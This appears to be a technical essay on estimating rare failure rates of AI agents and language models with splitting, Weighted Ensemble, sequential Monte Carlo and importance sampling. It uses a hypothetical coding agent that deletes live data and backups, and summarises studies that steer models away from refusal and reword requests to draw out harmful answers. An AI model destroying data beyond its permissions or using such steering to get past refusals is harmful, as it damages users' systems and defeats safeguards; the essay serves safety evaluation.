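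*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* instead recommends a Bayesian model for grouped data. For branching, the model would assume that V follows a beta distribution across branch states, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. One parameter sets the average of V, and another sets how closely the states' values cluster around it. The tester estimates both from the failure counts, then combines the average with the share of episodes that branched. With only 20 states, the result will depend noticeably on the tester's choice of prior distributions, so it is worth trying more than one set.

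If none of the 1,000 continuations fails, every score is zero and the standard error formula returns zero, which is wrong. A tester who assumes that all credentials states are equally dangerous can conclude with 95% confidence that V is below about 0.3%, and hence that P is below about 0.00006. Without that assumption, the tester can conclude only that P is below about 0.3%, the same bound that 1,000 full rollouts would have given. This is because a kind of state that arises in 0.3% of episodes and always leads to a deletion would have a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 episodes.

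### Dividing the budget

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on new episodes, which find more branch states, or on more continuations from each state. Let an episode cost c₁ and a continuation c₂, and let q be the share of episodes that reach a branch state. The expected cost of the test is N(c₁ + qRc₂). L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, define the efficiency of an estimator as 1 divided by the product of its variance and its cost, so the tester wants to make that product as small as possible. It is

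(A + W/R)(c₁ + qc₂R) = Ac₁ + Wqc₂ + Aqc₂R + Wc₁/R.

N has cancelled out, and only the last two terms depend on R. One rises with R and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

R* = √( (W/A) × c₁/(qc₂) ).

The ratio c₁/q is the average compute needed to find one branch state. In the credentials example that is 50 episodes' worth, while a continuation takes 0.2 of an episode, so finding a state takes 250 times as much compute as running one continuation from it. The best R is then about 159 if all the states have V = 0.01, and about 47 if a tenth of them have V = 0.1.

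The next table shows what happens for other choices of R when the total budget is 1,200 episode-equivalents.

| Continuations per state | Full episodes | Relative standard error, equal V | Relative standard error, unequal V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,195 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 1,154 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 160 | 732 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.38 | 1.13 |

The error changes little between 50 and 160 continuations per state, so the tester doesn't need to find R* exactly. Going far beyond R* increases the error when the states differ, because the extra continuations replace episodes that would have found more of the dangerous states.

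Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, derive a similar formula for the best size of a therapy group in a medical trial:

√( (cost per group / cost per person) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

With ρ = 0.09 and a cost ratio of 250, the formula for trials gives a group size of 50, close to the 47 above. The two differ because a researcher running a trial chooses how many groups to recruit, whereas the number of branch states is random and adds to the error. The difference matters most when the states are equally dangerous. Then ρ is zero and the formula gives an unlimited group size, but a tester still needs new episodes to learn how often the agent obtains credentials.

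To use either formula, the tester has to know how much V varies. The variance of the observed failure shares in a pilot overestimates this, because the shares also vary by chance. If V is exactly 0.01 at every state and the tester runs 50 continuations from each, the shares will still have a standard deviation of 0.014. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) analyses the same bias in studies of how much each uncertain input contributes to a simulation's output. To correct for it with failure counts, the tester calculates V̂(1 − V̂)/(R − 1) for each state, where V̂ is the observed share at that state, then averages the results and subtracts that average from the variance of the shares. With the four and six deletions above, the raw variance is 0.00099 and the corrected variance is 0.00081.

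A pilot with so few failures will still leave A very uncertain. Candel and van Breukelen recommend a maximin design, in which the tester specifies a plausible range for each unknown and then chooses the design that performs best in the worst case. If the two versions of the credentials example mark the ends of the range, the worst case is the unequal one, and the tester should run about 50 continuations per state. If the states are in fact equally dangerous, this choice raises the error only from 0.33 to 0.38.

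The tester also can't predict exactly how much compute the test will take, since the number of branch states could easily be 12 or 28 instead of 20. One solution is to fix the total number of continuations in advance, say 1,000, and divide them as evenly as possible among the branch states reached. L'Ecuyer and colleagues call this fixed effort, as opposed to fixed splitting, where R is constant. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the tester scores each episode by its own share of failures and the division doesn't depend on how any continuation ends. However, the tester has to store every snapshot until all the episodes have finished, and only then can run the continuations.

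### Failures that bypass the branch point

The full episodes also cover failures that never pass through a branch state. In the earlier variant of the example, agents without credentials destroy live data through a deployment script in 1 episode in 10,000, and P is 0.000298. The estimator stays the same because an episode that fails without meeting the rule already scores 1.

But each of these failures has a weight of 1, compared with 1/50 for a failed continuation, so the relative standard error rises from 0.38 to 1.08. The deployment script causes only a third of the failures but accounts for 94% of the variance. More continuations from the credentials states would barely reduce the error. The tester would have to run more episodes, or add a rule that also branches when the agent is about to use the script.

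Episodes that the rule selects for branching at a random call also need no special treatment. The tester uses the first branch point in each episode, whether it comes from the credentials trigger or the random choice, and scores the episode by the average outcome of the continuations from that point. If an episode ends before the chosen call, the tester scores it by its own outcome.

In about nine tests out of ten, none of the 980 or so episodes without credentials would contain a deletion. The estimate would then be close to 0.0002, and its standard error would not reflect the existence of the deployment script. From those episodes alone, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that agents without credentials destroy live data less than about 0.3% of the time, fifteen times the estimate of P. For a tighter bound on P, the tester needs evidence from outside the test, such as a check of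 the access controls showing that live data can be deleted only with those credentials.

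## Branching repeatedly towards very rare failures

One round of branching helps little if even the branch states almost never lead to failure. If V at those states is 0.0001, a tester still needs 10,000 continuations to see one failure. In multilevel splitting, the tester branches again whenever a continuation reaches a riskier state, and repeats this until some runs fail.

### Multiplying the chances of passing each level

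The tester first defines a series of events, or levels, such that a run can reach each one only after reaching all the earlier ones. The last level is the failure. Let p₁ be the chance that an episode reaches level 1, and let pₖ be the chance that a run which has reached level k − 1 goes on to reach level k. With m levels,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

Chemists use the same product to estimate how often a molecule changes from one stable form to another. In *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026), for example, the levels are values of a coordinate that measures progress towards the new form.

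Suppose a more careful version of the coding agent deletes both the live data and the backups in one episode in a million. The tester could use six levels:

1. The agent learns the address of the live system.
2. It obtains production credentials.
3. It logs in to the live database.
4. It writes a script that would delete live data.
5. It runs the script.
6. It deletes the backups as well.

If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level, P is 0.1⁶, or 0.000001. Estimating P with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million full rollouts. With splitting, the estimate of each pₖ from N independent runs has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. The six variances add up to about 54/N, which equals 0.01 when N is 5,400. The six stages then take 32,400 runs in total, and most of them start partway through an episode. If a full episode lasts three minutes, 100 machines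 would take nearly six years to run the full rollouts and at most about 16 hours to run the splitting test.

This calculation assumes that a run's chance of passing a level doesn't depend on its state when it entered the previous level. The next table uses the same assumption to show how many runs a tester would need with other numbers of equally difficult levels.

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Runs per level | Runs in total |
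| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 3,280 | 29,500 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1,990 | 39,800 |

Most of the saving in runs comes from the first few stages. A tester who can identify only three reliable stages on the way to a failure needs less than three times as many runs as one who can identify six.

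### Fixed splitting and fixed effort

In fixed splitting, the tester decides in advance how many copies to make at each level:

1. Start N episodes, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. When a run first reaches level k, save a snapshot and replace the run with Rₖ continuations, each with 1/Rₖ of its weight.
3. Let each continuation run until it reaches the next level or the episode ends.
4. Add up the weights of the runs that reach the last level.

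In fixed effort, the tester decides how many runs to make at each level:

1. Start N episodes, and save a snapshot whenever one first reaches level 1. The share that reach it is the estimate of p₁.
2. Start N continuations from these snapshots, divided among them as evenly as possible, with any remainder assigned at random. The share that reach level 2 is the estimate of p₂.
3. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares.

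Both estimates are unbiased because, as in a single round, the copies of a run have on average the same total weight as the run they replace.

Fixed splitting needs little storage, because the tester can follow one line of descent to its end before starting the next, keeping only one snapshot per level at a time. But the number of runs depends on how well the tester guesses the chances of passing. With p = 0.1, ten copies per level keep the number of runs steady. If the tester starts with 5,400 episodes and makes 20 copies instead, the last stage has about 173,000 runs. With five copies, it has about 170. Fixed effort avoids this problem, but the tester has to store each level's snapshots until that level is finished, as in a single round. In the example, that means about 540 snapshots per level.

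A test with too few runs can end early because no run passes a level. If the tester makes only 20 runs per level, there is a 12% chance of this at each level, and a 54% chance that the test ends with an estimate of zero. The tester has to include these zeros in the average, because discarding them as failed tests would overestimate P by a factor of about 2.2.

The safest way to measure the error is to repeat the whole test. The tester can do ten separate tests with 540 runs per level, instead of one with 5,400, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the ten estimates. The ten tests are independent, even though the runs within each test share ancestors.

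### When most survivors share one ancestor

The figure of 5,400 runs can be far too low if the risk score is poor. Suppose levels 1 to 5 count how many commands the agent has sent to the live system, and level 6 is still the failure. A tenth of runs pass each level on average, as before. One in a thousand of the runs at level 1 has write access, and runs with write access fail 1% of the time. The others have read-only access, so they can never delete anything, however many commands they send. P is still 0.000001 (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01).

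With 5,400 episodes, about 540 runs reach level 1, and the expected number of those with write access is 0.54. In 58% of tests, none have it. The read-only runs can still pass levels 2 to 5 at close to the usual rate, so nothing looks wrong until every run stops short of the failure and the estimate is zero.

In another 31% of tests, exactly one run has write access. With ten copies at each level, that run's descendants produce about 1,000 failures, and the estimate is nearly twice P. Because these failures all come from one state, they are no better evidence of how often such states arise than a single failure would be.

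If the chance of passing is the same from every entry state, the roughly 540 failures descend from about 155 different level-1 states. A tester should therefore record each run's ancestors and report the number of distinct ancestors among the failures. In the example with write access, the tester would need at least a million initial episodes to reduce the relative error to 10%. That is a hundredth of the number needed with full rollouts, but 185 times the 5,400 from the simple calculation.

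*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) discusses the same problem in simulations of particles. With too few repetitions of the test, two risk scores could give confidence intervals that didn't overlap, even though both estimates were unbiased. The paper relates this to a problem known as "apparent bias", in which the average over all possible tests is correct, but most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

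### Choosing the levels during the test

A tester who doesn't know the chances of passing can let the runs determine the levels. The adaptive multilevel splitting algorithm described by Bréhier and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run n full episodes and note the highest risk score that each one reached.
2. Take the k-th lowest of these scores as the new level, and retire every run that never exceeded it. Call the number of retired runs K.
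3. Replace each retired run with a continuation of a randomly chosen survivor, starting from the state in which the survivor first exceeded the level.
4. Multiply the weight of all the current runs by (n − K)/n.
5. Repeat until the level passes a threshold that every failing run must exceed. The estimate is the total weight of the current runs that contain the failure.

*Approximating committor functions* (2026) points out that each round is equivalent to placing a level that a run passes with probability 1 − K/n.

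With the ideal risk score, the estimate's relative variance is −ln(P)/n, so a tester needs an n of about 1,380 to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within 10%. If the tester retires one run at a time (k = 1), about 19,000 more runs follow, and each has to finish before the next can start. At a minute per continuation, that takes 13 days. If the tester instead retires 100 runs at a time and continues their replacements in parallel on 100 machines, about 184 rounds are enough. These take three hours and give almost the same precision.

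Earlier proofs that the estimate is unbiased assumed the ideal score. Bréhier and colleagues proved it for any risk score, any number of runs and any k, and for a wider family of algorithms that they call generalised adaptive multilevel splitting. Translated to agents, their conditions are:

- A continuation from a saved state has the same distribution as the rest of an ordinary run from that state, so the snapshot has to be complete.
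- The branch point is the first state in which the score is strictly above the level.
- The levels never fall. The tester chooses each level, and decides when to stop, using only what the runs did up to that level.
- The tester uses only that same information to decide how many copies to make of a run. The expected number is never zero, and each copy's weight is the run's weight divided by the expected number.
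- The algorithm is certain to finish. In addition, either the number of rounds has a fixed upper limit or the weights, including those of retired runs, always add up to exactly 1.

A tester would break the fourth condition by reading the survivors' complete transcripts and copying the ones that ended badly. But the tester can still favour a neglected route to failure. For example, runs that approach the live data through a deployment script could get twice as many copies as the rest, as long as each copy gets half the weight.

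The rule for ties matters more for agents than for particles. A particle's position is continuous, so two runs rarely have the same highest score. A judge model that rates risk from 0 to 10 will often produce ties. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 episodes never score above 0. The algorithm retires all 700 at once and multiplies the weight by 0.3. If the tester instead retired them one at a time, replacing each with a branch from a run that had scored above 0 and multiplying the weight by 0.999 each time, the weight after 700 rounds would be 0.50, and the final estimate would be 1.65 times too high. Ties can also end a test early. If all the current runs have the same highest score, the algorithm would have to retire all of them, so it stops.

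The threshold in step 5 excludes failures that never get a high score. To include them, the tester can keep the retired runs, each with the weight it had when it was retired, and add the weights of any that contain the failure. The proof also covers this total. A rare failure in a run retired early would have a large weight and make the estimate much less precise, but leaving it out would make the estimate too low.

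Splitting can also be used without continuing a run. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply it to a language model's internal activations to estimate the chance of a rare output token. They alter each copy of the activations with small random moves guided by the model's gradients, because the copies would otherwise stay identical to the original. Agent testers don't need this step, because sampling from the model makes copied runs diverge.

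### Weighted Ensemble sampling of text

Weighted Ensemble sampling, the method that Liu and colleagues apply to half-written texts, dates from 1996, when Huber and Kim introduced it to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Unlike level-based splitting, it keeps some runs in every region, including those that look safe. It starts with N empty prefixes, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps at fixed intervals:

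1. The unmodified language model extends each prefix by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
2. The algorithm sorts the prefixes into groups, called bins, that should differ in their chance of leading to the rare event.
3. Each occupied bin gets about the same number of places for the next round. The algorithm fills them by drawing prefixes from the bin with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the places.

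Suppose there are 1,000 prefixes of equal weight, of which 990 look harmless and ten look suspicious. We sort them into a harmless bin and a suspicious bin, then resample 500 prefixes from each. Each bin's total weight is divided equally among its new prefixes, so the harmless ones get 0.99/500 = 0.00198 each and the suspicious ones get 0.01/500 = 0.00002 each. Each suspicious prefix now has about 50 copies, and roughly half of the harmless ones have been dropped. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished texts that contain it.

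Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased by tracking the sum of weight times V over all prefixes, where V is a prefix's chance of leading to the event. Extending a prefix leaves the expected sum unchanged, because its V is the average of V over the possible next prefixes. Redistribution also leaves the expected sum unchanged. In a bin with total weight W and n places, a prefix of weight w fills each place with probability w/W, and each place has weight W/n. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w. The sum starts at P and ends as the estimate, so the expected value of the estimate is P. This holds for any choice of bins that uses only what has happened so far.

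The choice affects only precision. When there are many prefixes, a bin at one checkpoint contributes variance proportional to π²H/α, where π is the chance that ordinary text falls in the bin, α is the bin's share of the places, and H is the variance of V at the next checkpoint among texts that start from the bin. A good bin therefore contains prefixes with similar prospects. The best share of places is proportional to π√H, but H is unknown, so Liu and colleagues gave each bin the same number of places.

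They formed the bins in two ways. In the first, they scored the unfinished text with the classifier that defines the event. They set the boundaries between bins at the median score, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th and so on, plus some fixed scores, so that the few high-scoring prefixes were sorted more finely. But the first few words of a text give a classifier little information. In the second, they clustered the prefixes into 12 groups by the language model's internal representations. The hybrid method used clusters early in the text and the classifier later.

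The first task was to estimate how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, continues a story with something toxic. Each continuation was 20 tokens long, and each test used 14,336 prefixes, with a redistribution every four tokens. The table gives fuller results for the prompt mentioned in the previous section. That prompt's rate of 1.24 per 100,000 comes from about a million ordinary samples, and the row for ordinary sampling is calculated from it.

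| Method | Tests that returned zero | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between tests | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Random bins | 91.2% | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Classifier only | 5.9% | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Best hybrid | 2.9% | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

With random bins, nine tests in ten returned zero and the rest averaged about 20 times the true rate, which is a clear case of apparent bias. A method that finds many failures can still estimate their rate poorly. The classifier-only method nearly always found toxic texts, yet it needed 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

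Even the best hybrid was imprecise. A single test had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true rate, and reducing that to 10% of the true rate would take about 3.7 million prefixes, compared with 8 million ordinary samples. This 2.16-fold gain is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 40 tests per method, but the percentages of zero results fit 34 tests, and either number is small for such variable results. They also tried several hybrids, so the best one's result may be partly due to luck.

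The reported effective sample size for the best hybrid is 752, which would normally suggest a relative error of about 4%. But the formula uses only the weights of the toxic texts and treats those texts as independent, when many of them may share everything but their last four tokens. The spread between tests is a much better guide to the error, and it corresponds to less than one independent toxic text per test.

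The second task used larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each test used 1,024 prefixes and responses of up to 256 tokens. For Llama, the hybrid's estimates were closer to the reference rates than those of two methods that learn an altered behaviour to sample from. It is less clear whether the hybrid beat ordinary sampling. On a disinformation request that succeeded 2.6% of the time, its estimates from five tests had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with an expected 0.50 for 1,024 ordinary samples. On a request about drugs that succeeded 0.25% of the time, the standard deviation was 0.07 percentage points for the hybrid, compared with an expected 0.16 for ordinary sampling.

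Weighted Ensemble sampling also lets testers change the definition of failure without generating new texts. Because the original model writes all the text, they can judge the finished texts again under the new rule and reuse the texts' weights. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a test, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The hybrid estimates were within about 2% of the new rate, whereas the two methods with altered behaviour underestimated it by about 60%. Testers of agents often revise a judge's instructions after reading the first transcripts, so reusing those transcripts could save them a lot of repeated work.

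All of these results come from text generation without tools, so the algorithm only had to copy the text so far. For an agent, it would have to copy the whole state and would probably redistribute the runs after tool calls. With 14,336 runs in progress at once, the tester would need a separate copy of the environment for each, or would have to save and restore the environments in turn. The hybrid also needs access to the model's internal representations, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide. Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate text-embedding model's representations instead, but did not test this.

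### Agentic Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a population of partial runs, weight them, and copy or drop them according to their weights. Weighted Ensemble sampling is one such method, and Bréhier and colleagues show that adaptive splitting is another, with its levels playing the role of time. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used sequential Monte Carlo to get better results from tool-using agents whose models they couldn't train.

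Their method runs 15 trajectories in parallel and, at chosen steps, draws a new set of 15 from them with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The target is the agent's ordinary distribution of trajectories, with the probability of each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Here r is the total reward, and a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. The weight of a run at step t is

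wₜ = wₜ₋₁ × exp(J(sₜ) − J(sₜ₋₁) + rₜ₋₁/β),

where rₜ₋₁ is the reward at the previous step and J(sₜ) is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward from step t onwards/β) over continuations from sₜ. In other words, a run gains weight when its prospects improve. Hwang and colleagues estimate J with a small language model trained on the agent's earlier runs. They need neither the agent's internal representations nor its output probabilities.

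They tested the method on agents in WebShop (buying products from a simulated shop), SciWorld (carrying out simulated science experiments) and TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft). The table compares the reward from a single run, the highest reward among 15 independent runs, and the highest reward among 15 runs with resampling.

| Environment | Agent's model | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
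| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from making 15 attempts. Resampling improved results further in five of the six cases, but made GPT-5.1 worse on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's runs there were too alike for the value model to learn which ones were promising, so the method dropped some good ones.

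These results come from agents with tools and changing environments, but they measure reward, not how accurately a probability is estimated. To estimate a failure rate this way, a tester would have to change several things.

The reward would become 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and β would have to be small. With β = 1, a state with V = 0.01 gets only 1.7% more copies than a state with V = 0, so resampling would hardly favour it. With β = 0.1, it gets about 220 times as many. The value model would also need examples of failures in its training data. If the agent fails once in a million episodes, its earlier runs will contain none, and the tester would have to train the value model on a more common event, such as obtaining credentials.

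The tester would also have to keep track of the weights. Hwang and colleagues reset them to be equal after each resampling and keep only the best run at the end. This works for completing a task, but it discards information about how rare the chosen runs were. To estimate P, the tester would need to divide each run's weight by its expected number of copies, then add up the weights of all the failing runs at the end. An inaccurate value model would then make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

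Fifteen runs per level would be far too few. With six levels and a 10% chance of passing each, the test would estimate the failure rate as zero about 75% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo also has a known weakness when rewards are sparse, and rare failures are an extreme case of this. Hwang and colleagues mention earlier work on planning which found that, with sparse rewards, the standard method soon leaves only a few distinct runs.

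## Making the risky step more likely and correcting for it

With splitting, a tester still has to wait for the agent to take each risky step on its own. Importance sampling avoids this wait by running an altered agent (the proposal) and weighting each run so that the total represents the ordinary agent (the target). This can take much less compute than splitting when the tester alters only one or two decisions, but the weights usually become too uneven to be useful when the alterations run through a long trajectory.

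### The weight of a trajectory

Let aₜ be the agent's t-th output, oₜ the environment's response to it, and hₜ everything that came before. Under the target, a trajectory x has probability

p(x) = Πₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) × e(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where e describes the environment. Under the proposal it has probability

q(x) = Πₜ q(aₜ | hₜ) × e(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

Let F(x) be 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 otherwise. Then

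P = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) = E_q[w(x)F(x)],

where the weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Πₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ).

The tester runs the proposal N times, adds up the weights of the runs that fail, and divides by N.

The environment's terms cancel because a server responds to a command the same way whichever model wrote it. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely the server was to return a particular error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same holds for a simulated user's messages. A step where the proposal behaves exactly like the target contributes a factor of 1, so the product only needs to include the altered steps.

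Each output is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product of token probabilities. If the model reasons before it acts, the product must include the reasoning tokens. Both probabilities must also reflect the sampling settings, such as the temperature.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failing trajectory that the target can, which statisticians call the shared-support condition. The credentials example had a variant in which agents without credentials sometimes destroyed live data through a deployment script. A proposal that always obtains the credentials would break the condition there, and the tester would miss those failures however many runs they made.

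The ideal proposal is q*(x) = p(x)F(x)/P. Under it, every run fails and has weight P, so a single run gives the exact answer. If the environment's responses are predictable, this proposal chooses each output with its ordinary probability multiplied by V(next state)/V(current state). Like the ideal risk score, it depends on the unknown V, so the tester can only approximate it.

### One altered decision

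Suppose the coding agent is in a credentials state and the outcome depends only on its next command, which deletes live data 1% of the time. The tester raises this probability to 50%. A run with a deletion then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a run without one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average weight is 1, as it should be.

In 100 such runs, about 50 end in a deletion. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing by 100 gives the correct rate of 1%. The relative standard error is 10%. The tester would need 9,900 ordinary continuations to get an error that small.

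Splitting and importance sampling give the same expected total weight. Splitting runs more copies of the agent without changing its behavior. Fifty copies, each with a weight of 1/50 and a 0.01 chance of deleting the data, contribute 50 × 0.01 × 1/50 = 0.01 on average. Importance sampling instead changes the agent's behavior so that a single run deletes the data half the time, with a weight of 0.02 when it does, for an expected weight of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

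Importance sampling needs far fewer runs here, but it needs a proposal and the probabilities of what both models write. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020), a study of power systems, describes not having to find a proposal as a key advantage of splitting.

### Failures that take several forms

An agent can delete data in more than one way, and a proposal may make some of them more likely than others. Suppose half of the 1% comes from a direct database command and half from a cleanup script. The tester's proposal raises the probability of the direct command from 0.5% to 50% but lowers that of the script from 0.5% to 0.001%.

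In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs each, no script appears. The estimate is about 0.5%, half the true rate, and it looks precise because every deletion has the same weight of 0.01. In the other 1% of tests, a script appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to about 50%. The estimates still average 1% over all tests, but their variance is about 250 times that of plain Monte Carlo, even though half of the runs fail.

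Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, relative to P², is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. The term χ² is the variance of the weights among failing runs, divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if the proposal makes every failing trajectory more likely by the same factor. In the example with a single decision, r is 0.5 and χ² is 0, so the relative variance is 1/N. With the neglected script, r is still about 0.5 but χ² is about 12,500.

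A tester can't rely on the observed weights to show whether the proposal neglects some routes to failure. The effective sample size is calculated only from the trajectories in a batch of runs, so it doesn't account for the neglected ones. Yang and colleagues use it to guide training but warn that it can't prove that the proposal covers every route.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied rare failures in models that developers had fine-tuned to write more secure programs. In one task, the model had to compare two secret tokens, and it failed if it used a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. To make such failures common, the researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed the log-probability of each possible next token and shifted those log-probabilities in the opposite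 direction.

They then estimated the original failure rate from the same batch of outputs in two ways: importance sampling and extrapolation. The extrapolation used the token probabilities of the failing outputs to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the push, then followed a straight line back to the unaltered model. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure had one form. For whole function bodies, the failures took several forms that the altered model did not always reproduce, and importance sampling sometimes had large errors, which the extrapolation avoided. The extrapolation isn't unbiased, since it assumes a straight line, but 37 of the method's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

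A simple protection is to take a fixed share λ of the runs from the target itself. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when sampling test questions. The weight becomes

w = p / (λp + (1 − λ)q),

which can never exceed 1/λ. If a tenth of the runs in the deletion example come from the ordinary agent, the script's weight falls from 500 to about 10, and the variance falls by a factor of 50. It is still five times that of plain Monte Carlo, so the mixture limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't make it a good one.

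### Why long trajectories spoil the weights

Even a proposal that neglects nothing can fail if it alters too many steps. Suppose each altered step adds independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to the logarithm of the weight. A typical step then multiplies or divides the weight by about 1.35. The variances add, so after 100 steps the log weight has a variance of 100 × 0.3² = 9. The effective sample size for such weights is N divided by the exponential of the variance, which here is about N/8,100.

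| Altered steps | Variance of the log weight | Effective size of 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9,139 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4,066 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 1,054 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 111 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.2 |

After 100 steps, 10,000 weighted samples give an estimate about as precise as one unweighted sample would. Half of the total weight belongs to the heaviest runs, roughly one in 740, and the median weight is 0.011, although the average is 1. Most tests will therefore contain too few of the heavy runs and give an estimate that is too low.

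*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the χ² divergence between target and proposal, which here grows exponentially with the number of altered steps. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general conditions the required number of samples is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target. In this example D is half the variance of the log weight, or 4.5 after 100 steps and 45 after 1,000. The estimated number of samples therefore also grows exponentially, from about 90 for 100 steps, which is too low when the log weight varies this much, to about 3 × 10¹⁹ for 1,000 steps.

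A coding agent's episode may contain 60 tool calls, each with dozens or hundreds of tokens. If the proposal changes the probability of every token, the weight is a product of thousands of ratios. With splitting, the weight changes only when the tester copies or drops a run, so the number of tokens doesn't affect it. Importance sampling therefore suits a few decisions that the tester can identify in advance, and the ordinary agent should make all the others.

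### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on single replies from five small open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

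To build a proposal, they compared the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less. They kept the proposal close to the target in two ways:

- **Mixing:** at each token, the proposal's probabilities are a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's.
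- **Switching:** the steered model writes a set number of tokens, and the target writes the rest.

Mixing guarantees shared support. But if the target has a share α at every token, the weight is bounded by 1/α per token, so the weight of a whole reply can still be enormous. The steering strength, mixing share and switching point were chosen by a grid search on a tenth of the requests. The best setting gave harmful answers the highest probability, with each answer counted by its weight.

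With 1,000 samples per request, the importance sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts. Importance sampling had the largest advantage for the rarest misbehaviour.

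The brute-force figures can't confirm the smallest estimates. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Estimates that small may be correct, or they may be too low because the proposal produced harmful answers in wordings the target would hardly ever use and missed more likely ones.

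The rate also depends a lot on how the user words the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling also supports the general finding. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. Even a precise rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate across users, and the same is probably true for an agent tested on a single task.

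### Switching back as a form of branching

Once the target takes over from the steered model, every later step has a ratio of 1, so the weight is fixed at the switch. If the steered model has brought the run to a risky state s, the target then fails with probability V(s), just as it would when continuing from a snapshot of s. The method differs from one round of branching only in how the run reaches the risky state. In branching, the target has to get there by chance, whereas the steered model gets there more often and the weight corrects for the difference.

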